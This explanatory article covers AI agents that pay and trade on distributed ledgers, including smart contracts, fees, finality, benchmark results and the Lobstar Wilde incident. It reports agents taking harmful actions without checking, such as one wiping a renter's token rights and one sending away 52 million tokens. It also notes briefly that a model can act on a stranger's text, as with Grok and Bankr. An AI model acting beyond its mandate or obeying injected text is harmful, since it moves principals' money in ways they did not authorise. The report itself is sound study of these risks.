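# Smart contracts and distributed ledgers for software agents in business transactions

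## Ledgers, smart contracts and software agents

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Agents have long been able to recommend a purchase or draft an order, but the money moved through bank accounts that people or firms had opened. A distributed ledger is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers maintain together, with no single one in charge. On public ledgers, any person or program can open an account and pay from it. Ledgers also store smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and transfer them according to set rules when called. Since about 2024, agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have held funds on ledgers, called smart contracts and paid other programs, often without a person approving each step.

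For example, a maker of machine parts might place a small order to have 10,000 customs records labeled with the right tariff codes. The firm's software purchasing agent finds another program online that offers to do the job for 2,000 dollars, or 20 cents a record. Nobody at the firm has dealt with the supplier before. The agent accepts and pays in a stablecoin, a ledger-based token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar.

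### One payment, step by step

Suppose the supplier wants the money on Ethereum. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain*, a survey from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that most agent activity takes place on Ethereum and the networks that run on top of it.

The payment starts from an account. An ordinary Ethereum account has a pair of keys, which are two long numbers. The private key is secret, and its holder can sign transactions for the account. The public key is calculated from the private key, and the account's address, a string of 40 characters after "0x", is calculated from the public key. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the private key from the public key, although the US standards agency NIST (2026) warns that a powerful enough quantum computer could do it. Opening an account is free and needs nobody's permission, so a program can have one. The funds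 stay on the ledger. Ethereum's guide *Ethereum accounts* states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". A wallet is the software or service that holds those keys and signs with them.

The agent's wallet now writes an instruction that lists the sender, the recipient, the amount, the highest fee the sender will pay, and a serial number, so that nobody can submit the same signed payment twice. The wallet signs the instruction with the private key, and any computer on the network can check that the signature matches the account. USDC, the dollar stablecoin that agents use most, is itself a smart contract that records how much each account holds. The wallet therefore addresses the instruction to that contract and puts the supplier's address and the amount in an attached data field. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so the 2,000 dollars are written as 2,000,000,000.

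Then there is the fee, which depends on how much computing the transaction needs. Ethereum measures this work in units of "gas", and a plain transfer of ether, the network's own currency, takes 21,000 units. A worked example in Ethereum's guide *Transactions* sets the price at 200 gwei a unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), made up of a base fee of 190 and a tip of 10:

21,000 × (190 + 10) = 4,200,000 gwei = 0.0042 ether

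The network destroys the base fee of 0.00399 ether, and the remaining 0.00021 ether goes to the computer that adds the payment to the record. The price per unit of gas rises and falls with demand. A stablecoin transfer uses more gas than a plain ether transfer because it runs a program, and the payer needs a little ether as well as the stablecoin unless somebody else covers the fee.

The wallet sends the signed instruction to a pool, where it waits with other people's. The computers that write the record, called validators, have each put down a deposit of at least 32 ether. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one of them at random to gather waiting transactions into a block, and other validators re-run those transactions and vote on the result. Each block also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it. Altering an old payment would change every later fingerprint, so the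 altered copy of the ledger would no longer match the others. A ledger of this type is called a blockchain. The first to become popular was Bitcoin, which somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) traces its parts to research from around 1990 on signed chains of documents and on agreement among unreliable computers.

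The supplier still has a reason to wait for finality, the point after which a ledger transaction can no longer be undone in practice. The risk is a double spend, in which the same coin appears in two different transactions because, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025), the voters supported both. On Ethereum, validators deposit ether and vote on a checkpoint block every 32 slots of 12 seconds, or 6.4 minutes. A checkpoint that wins votes worth two thirds of all the deposited ether becomes "justified", and when the next one wins the same majority, the earlier one becomes final. For two conflicting checkpoints both to become final, each would need its two thirds. Since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, validators with at least a third of the deposits must have voted for both, and the protocol destroys the deposits of validators who do that. Undoing a final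 block would therefore cost an attacker at least a third of all the deposited ether, as Ethereum's *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* states, or many billions of dollars.

Fifteen minutes is a long time for two programs to wait. Many networks on top of Ethereum keep a faster record and post it to Ethereum in batches. The US exchange Coinbase launched one of them, Base, which has produced a complete block every 200 milliseconds since 5 November 2026. According to Base's *Transaction Finality*, a payment's batch reaches Ethereum after about two minutes and is final after about 20. Fewer than 0.00000002 percent of Base's transactions have ever been in a block that the network later replaced. A program that sells 20-cent lookups can reasonably deliver after 200 milliseconds, while a supplier owed 2,000 dollars by a stranger loses little by waiting 20 minutes.

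Finality protects the payee but disadvantages the payer. As Wu writes, an agent cannot undo a payment it has made on a ledger.

According to Wu, agents use dollar stablecoins rather than ether or bitcoin because they need to know what things will cost, and the ledgers' own currencies fluctuate too much for that. The Bitcoin Policy Institute put 9,000 hypothetical money decisions to 36 language models. By Wu's account, the models chose stablecoins for payments only 53 percent of the time, and bitcoin for long-term savings 79 percent of the time. The practical case for a stablecoin is that the parts maker keeps its books in dollars. However, a holder of USDC depends on a company, Circle, to redeem each token for a dollar.

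### Public and permissioned ledgers

Anyone can read the Ethereum ledger, make payments on it or become a validator. NIST calls such ledgers permissionless, and calls a ledger permissioned if an organisation or consortium decides who takes part. Hyperledger Fabric is software for building permissioned ledgers, and was designed around the needs of firms that must know their counterparties and keep their dealings confidential.

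Permissioned ledgers are faster than public ones, their costs are more predictable, and outsiders cannot read them. But their members have to trust the operators, who could block a transaction or change the rules. No single party can easily do either on a public ledger, but public accounts carry no names, fees vary, and by default everybody, including the parts maker's competitors, can see every payment.

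The parts maker and its regular suppliers could share a permissioned ledger, where each would know which firm was behind each account. The program that offers to classify the records is not a member, so this order probably needs a public one. On a public ledger, two programs can meet and trade within a second because neither needs permission to join, but for the same reason neither can identify the other from the ledger.

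### Smart contracts

The term "smart contract" is older than distributed ledgers. Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, defined it in *Smart Contracts* (1994) as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". His longer essay, also titled *Smart Contracts* (1996), describes the vending machine as an ancestor of the smart contract. The machine checks the buyer's coins, then hands over the goods and the change. Neither side has to trust the other, as long as breaking into the machine costs more than the coins inside are worth. Szabo wanted to build the terms of a deal into hardware and software in the same way, so that breaking them would be expensive from the start and courts would have less to do afterwards. He called these contracts "smart" only because they could do more than paper ones, and wrote that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied".

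Ethereum, which launched in 2015, provided a platform for running smart contracts. Its white paper, *Ethereum*, gives a shared treasury as an example. Person A can withdraw up to a set amount a day, and person B up to another. Together they can withdraw any amount, and A can cut off B's access. The code applies these limits to each withdrawal request, without a bank clerk.

A smart contract on Ethereum has an address and a balance like any other account, but it has no private key, and only its code can move what it holds. It does nothing until a transaction calls it. Every validator that checks the call runs the same code on the same inputs and has to reach the same result, so the contract cannot look something up on the web or consult a language model while it runs. It can use outside facts only when an oracle, a service that reports them, sends them in. Nobody can edit the code once it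 is on the ledger, though developers often have one contract pass its calls to another that they can replace.

The parts maker could apply the same rules with an ordinary script on its own server that paid the supplier when the finished file arrived. But the parts maker could also edit the script or switch it off just before the file was due, and the script would still need a bank to move the money. If a smart contract holds the 2,000 dollars, the parts maker has already handed over the money, and the supplier can read the conditions for its release before starting work.

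A legal contract, by contrast, is an agreement that a court will enforce, whatever its form. The treasury might belong to a single firm that has promised nothing to anybody, and two people can make a binding deal without code. Leefatt explains in *What Is a Smart Contract?* that an agreement's terms may be entirely in the code, in a written document that the code mirrors, or partly in each. Vessio, Beckmann and colleagues think "contract" is unsuitable as a computing term because it already has a meaning in law. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, also came to regret the term, and in October 2018 he said so on Twitter and suggested "persistent scripts" instead, as CryptoGlobe reports in *Vitalik Buterin Regrets Promoting Term Smart Contracts* (2018).

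Buterin (2014), in *DAOs Are Not Scary, Part 1*, described smart contracts that execute themselves "without any need, or any opportunity, for human intervention". The lack of opportunity matters as much as the lack of need. For example, if the code pays for a file that turns out to be worthless, a court might order a refund, but the code will not issue one unless someone programmed it to do so beforehand.

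### Software agents

When Buterin introduced Ethereum, he called a smart contract an "automated agent" with its own address and balance on the network, and the encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts* repeats this description. This use of "agent" is now confusing, because a smart contract is stored on the ledger and runs only when a transaction calls it, while the software agents in this field run on ordinary computers, decide what to do next, and send transactions to the ledger from outside.

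In an AI agent, a language model makes the decisions. It takes a goal in plain words, plans steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a wallet, reads the results and continues. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort the AI agents that work with ledgers by whether the user gives them a question to answer, an instruction to turn into a transaction, or a goal to pursue over many steps. They judged the goal-pursuing agents largely experimental in 2025. The parts maker's agent is a goal-pursuing agent, since its instructions set a task and a budget and let the program choose the supplier.

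Firms have run trading bots for decades, and a bot can also spend money without asking. But it follows written rules, and an engineer can check the program against them. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that each step from scripts towards language models has widened what the software can express and reduced what anyone can verify about it. They note that current proof methods cannot check even a model with 13 billion parameters in this way. The purchasing agent can deal with a supplier nobody anticipated when setting it up, but for the same reason nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

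Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, instead draws the boundary by whether a program can start or shape an economic transaction under delegated authority. A simple script that controls a wallet may therefore qualify, while a fluent customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. Gong's test seems the better guide to what a firm has to control, because a crude script with a private key can empty an account as easily as a sophisticated one. How the software makes decisions matters more for judging how far to trust it with the key.

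Lawyers use "agent" for a person with authority to bind another, the principal, as when a buyer signs an order for an employer. A program is not an agent in that sense. Gong uses economists' looser notion of delegation and keeps a human or an institution as the principal throughout. "The agent accepted the offer" is therefore shorthand, and whether the parts maker has accepted it through the program is a legal question.

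### From automated orders to agents with wallets

Long before smart contracts and distributed ledgers, companies used electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one company's computer sends another a purchase order in a fixed format and receives an invoice the same way. Szabo saw EDI as a primitive forerunner of the smart contract, and expected the contracting parties to use software agents "to do their electronic bidding". He also recognized that a cryptographic key does not by itself identify its owner.

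SingularityNET and Fetch.ai, both founded in 2017, set out to build marketplaces on ledgers where programs would sell one another services for the projects' own tokens, and Olas followed. Language models could not yet plan a task and use tools. Most automation on ledgers in those years consisted of rule-bound bots, as Gong describes them, that watched for price gaps or for loans they could close out.

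From about 2024 developers began giving wallets to language models. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that ledger-based AI agents had a market value of 8.6 billion dollars in December 2024. That figure reflects what people would pay for a stake in the agents and is a poor measure of the work they did. Wu, writing in May 2026, describes the typical agent as controlling its own wallet, in most cases with spending limits and a list of permitted actions set by its owners.

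### What the order leaves open

A human buyer who placed the 2,000-dollar order would have a sign-off limit, a list of approved suppliers, an invoice with 30 days to pay, and a phone number to call. Two programs on a public ledger have none of these unless somebody builds them, and each gap raises a question.

- Can the agent transact correctly? It has to get the token, the address and the amount right, and a final payment stays where it went.
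- Who authorised it? The signature proves that somebody or something used the key. It does not prove that a manager agreed to this supplier at this price.
- How does it pay: everything up front, on delivery, or 20 cents at a time?
- Was the work done? The ledger shows that 2,000 dollars moved, and nothing on it shows whether record 7,214 has the right tariff code.
- Who is the other side? An address could belong to a customs specialist, a student or a thief.
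- Is anyone bound? Two programs exchanged messages, and no person at either firm may have read them.
- Who bears the loss if the file is worthless, the key is stolen or the smart contract has a flaw?

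## How an agent makes a ledger transaction, and how it errs

The parts maker's agent has chosen a supplier and has to pay it 2,000 dollars in USDC. There are seven steps from the instruction to pay to a settled payment. A language model makes some of the choices in these steps, and ordinary code, which follows fixed rules, makes the others. The developer decides which choices to give the model, and that decision largely determines which mistakes can reach the ledger.

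### From instruction to settled payment

The agent starts by reading the ledger. The model decides what to look up, such as the firm's USDC balance or whether the account has enough ether for the fee. A tool, which is code that the model can call, fetches the figures. They may be out of date by the time the agent acts, for example if another program has paid a bill from the same account. The model can also misread a correct figure.

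Next the model picks a smart contract and one of its functions, here the USDC contract and its function for transferring tokens. Anybody can publish a token named USDC, so a model that searches by name may buy a worthless copy. Some purchases also need a preparatory transaction. If an escrow contract will collect the 2,000 dollars itself, the agent first has to approve it by recording in the USDC contract the maximum sum the escrow may take. An approval moves no money, so approving the wrong contract, or too large a sum, seems harmless at first.

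The choice must then be encoded as a string of bytes that specifies the function, the supplier's address and the amount. In *EVM-QuestBench*, a set of tests for models that write ledger transactions, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong address, unit or deadline can lose money permanently. Units are easy to get wrong because USDC has six decimal places and many other tokens have 18, so the number for 2,000 dollars is 12 zeros longer in those tokens. A USDC payment that uses the longer number fails harmlessly, since no account holds a trillion times the price. An error of three zeros is more dangerous because the account may hold enough to cover it. A model can also miscopy the address or use one it saw elsewhere. A developer can avoid both problems by having the model output only "supplier 17, 2,000 dollars" and having fixed code look up the address and convert the amount to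 the token's units.

Before sending the payment, the agent can simulate it on a copy of the ledger's current state, which shows how balances would change without recording anything. The simulation catches a transaction that would fail. But a payment of 20,000 dollars that should have been 2,000 can also succeed in simulation, so something has to compare the result with the order. Fixed code can do that if the order is stored as data, with a supplier, a token and an amount. If the order exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the model that prepared the payment also has to check it.

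Signing a transaction needs no judgment from the model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the model has no access to the private key. It writes an unsigned transaction, and a separate program signs it. The signing program is also the last place where code can refuse a payment, for instance one that exceeds a spending limit.

The wallet then broadcasts the signed transaction. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the agent does not know whether it has paid. If it asks the wallet for a new payment, that payment gets the next serial number, the network treats it as separate, and the supplier receives 4,000 dollars. Resending the same signed transaction is safe because it carries the old serial number. In *NFTBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the model Mistral Small 4 transferring a token successfully and then sending the transfer again. The second attempt failed because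 the token stood for a single item, which had already left the account. A second USDC payment would have gone through if the account had enough money.

Last, the agent waits for the transaction to become final. Code watches the ledger, and the model decides how to respond. A transaction can enter a block and still fail, for example because the balance was too low. The money then stays where it was, but the network keeps the fee. An agent that takes "included in a block" to mean "paid" would tell the supplier to start work on an unpaid order. If the payment succeeded but went to the wrong account, only the recipient can send it back.

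### How much the agent may do alone

Many agents stop before the signature. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, distinguishes five patterns of integration by how much authority the agent has. Applied to the customs order, they look like this:

- Read-only analytics: the agent studies the supplier's past payments on the ledger and reports to a human buyer. It can mislead the buyer but cannot spend anything.
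- Simulation and intent generation: the agent drafts the payment and rehearses it, and a person signs.
- Delegated execution: the agent pays by itself, within permissions that the parts maker has granted.
- Autonomous signing: the agent controls a key, and nobody stands between its decision and the ledger.
- Multi-agent workflows: one agent finds the supplier, another checks the price and another pays. If the agent that found the supplier passes on a wrong address, the paying agent receives it as an instruction.

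Products called agents often have less authority than the name suggests. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of investment agents on ledgers, reports that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades and can help carry them out, but the user has to approve each one.

To show why the later patterns are risky, Alqithami compares a ledger transaction with a request to an ordinary web interface, such as a weather service. A program can request the forecast as often as it likes, a wrong answer does little harm, and the program's key opens only that service. A ledger transaction is permanent, and the private key opens the whole account. The weather example overstates the difference for a business, since companies' programs already send payments through their banks' web interfaces. A card payment is a closer comparison. If the classified file never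 arrived, the parts maker could dispute the charge, and the bank could take the money back from the supplier. On a public ledger, nobody handles disputes or reverses payments unless the two parties build that into the deal.

### Intents, and who is watching

An agent can leave some of the steps to others by signing an intent, which states the outcome it wants but not how to reach it. *Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping one ether for at least 2,500 USDC. A transaction for the same swap would instead specify an exchange, a function and its inputs.

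Suppose the parts maker's account holds a different dollar stablecoin and the supplier accepts only USDC. The agent could sign an intent under which the supplier receives 2,000 USDC by noon and the parts maker gives up at most 2,010 of its own coin. Programs called solvers compete to find a way to do this, for a fee or whatever is left over. The agent no longer has to choose the exchange and function, which removes one source of error.

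The agent still has to state the right conditions. In the formal model of Xia and colleagues, an intent is a set of conditions on the state of the ledger afterwards, and the solver looks for any sequence of transactions that meets them. If the agent leaves out the limit of 2,010, the solver is not bound by it. The same survey found only one formal analysis of such systems, so firms have little theory for predicting how solvers behave when few of them compete or the conditions are loose.

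The usual route has a different weakness: anyone can see transactions in the pool before they take effect. Traders run programs that watch the pool and profit by getting their own transactions in first. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV). A plain transfer of 2,000 USDC offers them little, since the amount and the recipient are fixed. Exchanging one token for another is riskier because each trade moves the price. A trader can buy the token just before the agent does, let the agent's order push the price up further, and then sell.

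The agent protects itself with a slippage limit, the smallest amount it will accept in return. If it is trading 2,000 dollars and will accept ten percent less than the quoted amount, watchers can take up to about 200 dollars. With a one percent limit, they can take up to about 20 dollars.

A slippage limit does nothing about the effect of the agent's own order on the price. Many exchange contracts hold a reserve of two tokens and keep the product of the two amounts constant. Say a small one holds 10,000 of each of two dollar stablecoins. The agent pays in 2,000 of one:

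10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000
100,000,000 ÷ 12,000 = 8,333
10,000 − 8,333 = 1,667

The agent gets 1,667 dollars for its 2,000, before fees. The exchange quotes that amount in advance, so a one percent slippage limit sets the minimum at 1,650 dollars and does not block the trade.

*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models guard against this. Two small commercial models drafted trades and similar operations from 75 written requests, and the researchers ran the trades on a local copy of such an exchange. With each of three ordinary ways of prompting, 14 to 19 trades went through even though the order itself moved the price by more than five percent. The researchers then wrote fixed code that added a price check to any draft without one, which cut the number of bad trades from the same drafts from between 14 and 17 to zero. The code kept any limit the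 model had already set, so a very loose limit could still let a bad trade through. A cap that overrode the model's limits prevented this in a further test of 36 cases.

Trading bots also exploit human mistakes. Blockworks' *Ross Ulbricht donation wallet enjoys perfect PvE moment* describes a wallet that collected donations for Ulbricht, the founder of the Silk Road drug market. Somebody had sent it half the supply of a new token. Whoever controlled the wallet tried to sell 12 million dollars' worth, but set up the wrong type of exchange pool and mispriced the tokens. A trading bot detected the error, got the tokens cheaply and sold them for 600,000 dollars, while the wallet received nothing.

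### What rare errors cost

Suppose the customs order goes well, and the parts maker lets its agent make 5,000 payments of 40 dollars each every month. The agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the parts maker never recovers the money.

5,000 × 1/1,000 × 40 dollars = 200 dollars a month

The firm pays out 200,000 dollars a month, so it would hardly notice. Now suppose that one error in 100 is a slip of three zeros, which turns 40 dollars into 40,000:

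5,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 40,000 dollars = 2,000 dollars a month

Over time, the rare slip costs ten times as much as all the ordinary errors together, but it happens on average only once in 20 months. A firm has about a 55 percent chance of getting through its first year without one, and it would then estimate the cost of errors at 200 dollars a month when the expected figure is about 2,200.

Testing in advance doesn't help much either. To be 95 percent confident that slips happen less than once in 100,000 payments, the firm would need to see about 300,000 payments without one, which would take this agent five years. It is much easier to make the slip impossible, either by always keeping less than 40,000 dollars in the account or by using code that rejects any payment above 400 dollars, which would not affect the agent's normal work. Neither measure catches a 40-dollar payment to the wrong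 supplier, but those errors cost only 200 dollars a month.

The calculation also assumes that every wrong payment is a total loss. A regular supplier who received 40,000 dollars for a 40-dollar job would probably return the difference, while a stranger might not.

### Measured reliability

Researchers usually test agents on a private copy of a ledger, where transactions work as they would on the real one but move no real money. Yang and colleagues gave 20 models 107 tasks on a copy of BNB Smart Chain, a ledger that runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum, and repeated the tests five times with new amounts. Of the 107 tasks, 62 needed a single action, such as a transfer, and 45 needed several in the right order. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on average 35 of the 62 single-action tasks and 41 of the 45 longer ones. It had only one attempt at each single action, but in the longer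 tasks it could query the ledger, see whether a transaction had failed and try again. This feedback probably explains much of its higher pass rate on the longer tasks, and an agent in business use would normally have it too.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a transaction that runs also does what the user asked. They collected real Ethereum transactions from March 2025 to January 2026, had a language model write the request that each user might have made, and asked 16 models to turn the requests back into transactions. They then ran the models' transactions on a copy of Ethereum from just before the original transaction and compared the changes in balances. For GPT 5.2, 62 percent of transactions ran and 54 percent produced the right balances, so about one in eight of those that ran did the wrong thing. When the model's instructions included three similar past transactions as examples, 74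 percent ran and 70 percent were right, which lowered the error rate among those that ran to about one in 16. Some mismatches may have been reasonable readings of a loosely worded request. Transactions that run but do the wrong thing matter more than those that fail to run, which cost the payer at most the fee.

Wang and colleagues published tests of newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in November 2026. The tasks involve tokens that each represent a single item. Some of these tokens carry extra rights or have their own accounts attached. In one task, a user wants to give Bob a token but keep the 50 USDC in its attached account. The agent should withdraw the money before transferring the token. If the account is locked, the agent should stop, because transferring the token would also give Bob the money. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 202 of 213 tasks (95 percent), and Opus 5.5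 succeeded on 194.

The researchers also built 45 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same instruction but differed in one detail of the ledger's state, such as the lock. GPT-6.1 Sol got both tasks right in 42 pairs, while three of the 15 models got both right in two pairs or fewer.

Most models were poor at noticing when they should ask the user. Ten tasks deliberately left open a choice that only the user could make, and ten of the 15 models handled three or fewer of these tasks correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5 was told to give Bob the use of a token and did so without checking whether someone else was already renting it, which wiped out the existing renter's rights. The purchasing agent would face a similar choice if the parts maker told it to pay the supplier and there were two open invoices.

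Wang and colleagues also tested a grader that looks only at the final state. It passed 63 runs that broke a rule along the way, 43 of which involved approvals that the task forbade. A firm that checks only its agent's closing balance would miss the same violations.

The largest test with real money was a trading contest that the company DX Research Group ran on Base. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that 3,505 users funded one agent each and that the agents traded 12 joke tokens for 21 days. The agents made roughly 300,000 ledger actions worth about 20 million dollars, an average of about 67 dollars per action. Users could set preferences and write a strategy, but only the agents could place ordinary trades.

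Several times an hour, the model behind each agent chose to buy, sell or wait. Fixed code then checked the token, the balance, the size of the trade and the acceptable price. The smart contract that held each user's money let the agent swap tokens but not withdraw them. Of the transactions that passed the checks, 99.9 percent settled. This figure excludes transactions that the checks rejected, so it measures the last steps of the pipeline and not the model's decisions. A failure to settle is also a different kind of error from the one in the parts maker's arithmetic, because it leaves the money in the account.

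A separate internal test at the company better shows how much the model and the code each contribute. Claude 4 built a correct swap 87 percent of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 did so 96 percent of the time in March 2026. Adding the company's instructions and checks around the model raised this to 99.9 percent, cutting errors from 4 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

Agents that constructed transactions correctly did not necessarily trade well. In trials before the contest, 57 percent of the agents' decisions to sell cited rules that the model had invented. The share fell to 3 percent after the developers reworded the model's instructions. Moving one sentence about the 2.3 percent trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3 to 74 percent. In the contest, the most successful group of active users that Barton and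 colleagues identified was 87 people who set up their agents through the controls and never used the chat, and 41 percent of them finished with a profit.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an agent trying to give away about 300 dollars' worth of tokens sent roughly 1,500 times as much. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, with the OpenClaw agent framework. He gave it a Twitter account and a wallet with 50,000 dollars' worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana ledger, and it signed its own transactions. Strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and put five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. When people on Twitter begged it for money, the agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to them and publicly mocking them.

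In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (posting as pashpashpash) traces the mistake to a crash. The agent had produced a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider then rejected every later request in that conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old messages. It recovered its personality and its habit of sending money to beggars, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens, which it had never written to a file.

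On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought around 300 dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the purchase it had just made, and sent them all.

Reports of the tokens' value differ. The agent's own post, which ForkLog (2026) reproduces, gave a quarter of a million dollars. Pash put it at roughly 450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at 441,000. These are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a price that was changing fast. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around 40,000 dollars, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. That is the best available measure of what the tokens were worth that day, although the same number of tokens would later have been worth almost 550,000.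 Publicity drove up trading in the token, and the agent's wallet, which earned fees on each trade, soon held over 300,000 dollars. Some traders suspected a stunt.

The OECD incident database entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstood request. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but misread its own balance, and he found no sign that the recipient had tricked it. The amount was in the right units, the address was correct and the transaction settled normally, so a simulation would have shown nothing wrong. The agent could have found the right number of tokens to send by subtracting its balance before the purchase from its balance after it.

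## Authority: keys, spending limits and signed mandates

When the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away 52 million tokens, the Solana network checked the signature, found it valid and transferred the tokens. The signature showed that the agent's key had signed, but not that Pash, the agent's principal, had allowed or wanted the gift. Pash had allowed it only in the loose sense that he gave the agent a wallet without limits, and he did not want it.

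On an ordinary account, the network treats a valid signature as the owner's permission because the ledger holds no other record of what the owner permits, and nothing checks what the owner wanted. Gong argues that a firm now has to know not only that an account had authority to pay, but also whether every step that mattered stayed within the principal's mandate. That requires the limits to exist somewhere other than in the instructions to the model.

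### A bare key

Alqithami describes the power to sign as "a transferable bearer asset rather than a revocable permission". As with cash, whoever holds the key can use it. If the parts maker's account holds 50,000 dollars and the agent has the private key, the agent can spend all of it, even if it was told to spend only 2,000. If the key leaks, nobody can cancel it, so the firm can only try to move the money to a new account before someone steals it.

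The simplest remedy is to give the agent a separate account and put 2,000 dollars in it for this job. The firm can then lose no more than the balance. However, the agent can still pay that money to anybody, for anything, at any time, and somebody has to top up the account for every order.

### Splitting or sealing the key

A firm can also split a key so that no single computer holds all of it. In threshold signing, several parties each hold a share, and a set number of them, say two out of three, can produce a signature together without assembling the key. The ledger receives one ordinary signature. The parts maker could give one share to the agent and one to a wallet company, and lock the third in a safe. The wallet company would then help sign only payments that meet the firm's rules.

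Any two holders together can override the rules. The firm can combine the share in the safe with the agent's share, and would need to if the wallet company went out of business. Until then, the firm relies on the wallet company to apply the rules correctly, because the ledger shows only the finished signature. Revocation is quick because the wallet company only has to stop signing.

Secure hardware keeps the agent's key in a chip that signs with it and never releases it, so a thief who copies the agent's disk does not get the key. A thief who takes control of the agent can still request signatures as the agent does, for as long as the access lasts. Some hardware also runs a small program that checks each request against limits before signing, but whoever can update that program can override the limits.

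### Accounts with their own rules

With a split or sealed key, the spending limits are in a company's software, and the ledger still accepts any payment with a valid signature. A smart account puts the limits on the ledger. It is a smart contract, and its own code decides which requests are valid. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), also known as ERC-4337, proposed the most common design.

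The agent signs a request instead of an ordinary transaction and sends it to a separate pool. A program called a bundler collects requests from many accounts and submits them together to a shared contract, the entry point. The entry point first calls each account's code to check its request, then carries out the requests that passed. An account's code might accept the agent's key for payments of up to 2,000 dollars and require a manager's key for anything larger. Another contract, a paymaster, can cover the network fee or accept it in stablecoin, so the agent does not need to hold ether.

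The first check may read the account's own records but not the changeable records of other contracts, because otherwise a request could pass when the bundler simulates it and then fail on the ledger. The account can therefore compare a payment with a running total it keeps, but it cannot look up the price of ether on an exchange at this stage. This makes a dollar limit easier to enforce on stablecoin payments than on payments in ether.

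An owner named in the code can usually change the limits, and so can anyone who can replace the code. A firm that buys a ready-made smart account should find out who that is.

Many firms already have an ordinary account and want to keep its address. EIP-7702, a later change to Ethereum, lets the holder of the account's key sign a pointer from the account to a contract already on the ledger. The account then behaves much like a smart account. However, as Nethermind's *EIP-7702 Attack Surfaces* warns, the original private key keeps full control. Even if the contract requires two managers' signatures, the original key can still pay alone. The parts maker would have to keep that key offline and give the agent a different one with limited permissions.

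### Session keys and delegated permissions

The weaker key is usually called a session key. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, offers a version of this. Its *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an app that may spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether. The money stays in the user's account, and the app gets a session account that holds no tokens and is used only to request and exercise permissions. A thief who stole the session key on the first day could spend about 300 dollars over the month, and less if the user noticed.

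On the ledger, a contract called a delegation manager stands between the two accounts. In the draft standard by McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), *ERC-7710*, the owner's account authorises the manager to call it, and the manager does so when the holder of a permission requests an action. Small contracts called caveat enforcers each check one condition, and if any check fails, the action does not happen. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that without them a delegation carries "infinite and unbounded authority". MetaMask's browser extension does not let users sign plain delegations, which people cannot read, because one without limits could expose the whole wallet. It accepts permissions that it can display as an amount, a start time and a period, and the app can let the user change these before signing.

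The wallet company Dynamic advises developers to use unrestricted delegations only in trusted contexts, such as "agent wallets you control". That may be reasonable if the agent is a script. But a language model can act on text written by a stranger, as happened with the chatbot Grok and the payment bot Bankr, so controlling the wallet does not guarantee control over what it signs.

Owners can let a permission expire or cancel it with a ledger transaction, which takes effect only once it is on the ledger. Approvals the agent has given outlast the permission. If on day six the agent approves a contract to collect USDC, the USDC contract still holds that approval on day eight, after the agent's authority has ended.

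| Arrangement | What somebody who hijacks the agent can do | Who can override the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare private key | Empty the account | There are no limits |
| Split key | Request signatures, which another holder can refuse | Enough holders acting together |
| Key in secure hardware | Get signatures while the access lasts, unless the hardware checks requests | Whoever can update the checking program |
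| Smart account | Spend within the account's rules | The owner, and anybody who can replace the code |
| Ordinary account with EIP-7702 | Spend within the rules, if the agent has only a weaker key | Whoever holds the original key |
| Delegated permission | Spend what is left of the allowance | The owner of the account |

### What a mandate records

A smart account can refuse a payment, but the supplier can learn little from it about what the parts maker agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide a record of that agreement, mainly through mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2 was designed first for card payments, but it also has a sample for stablecoins.

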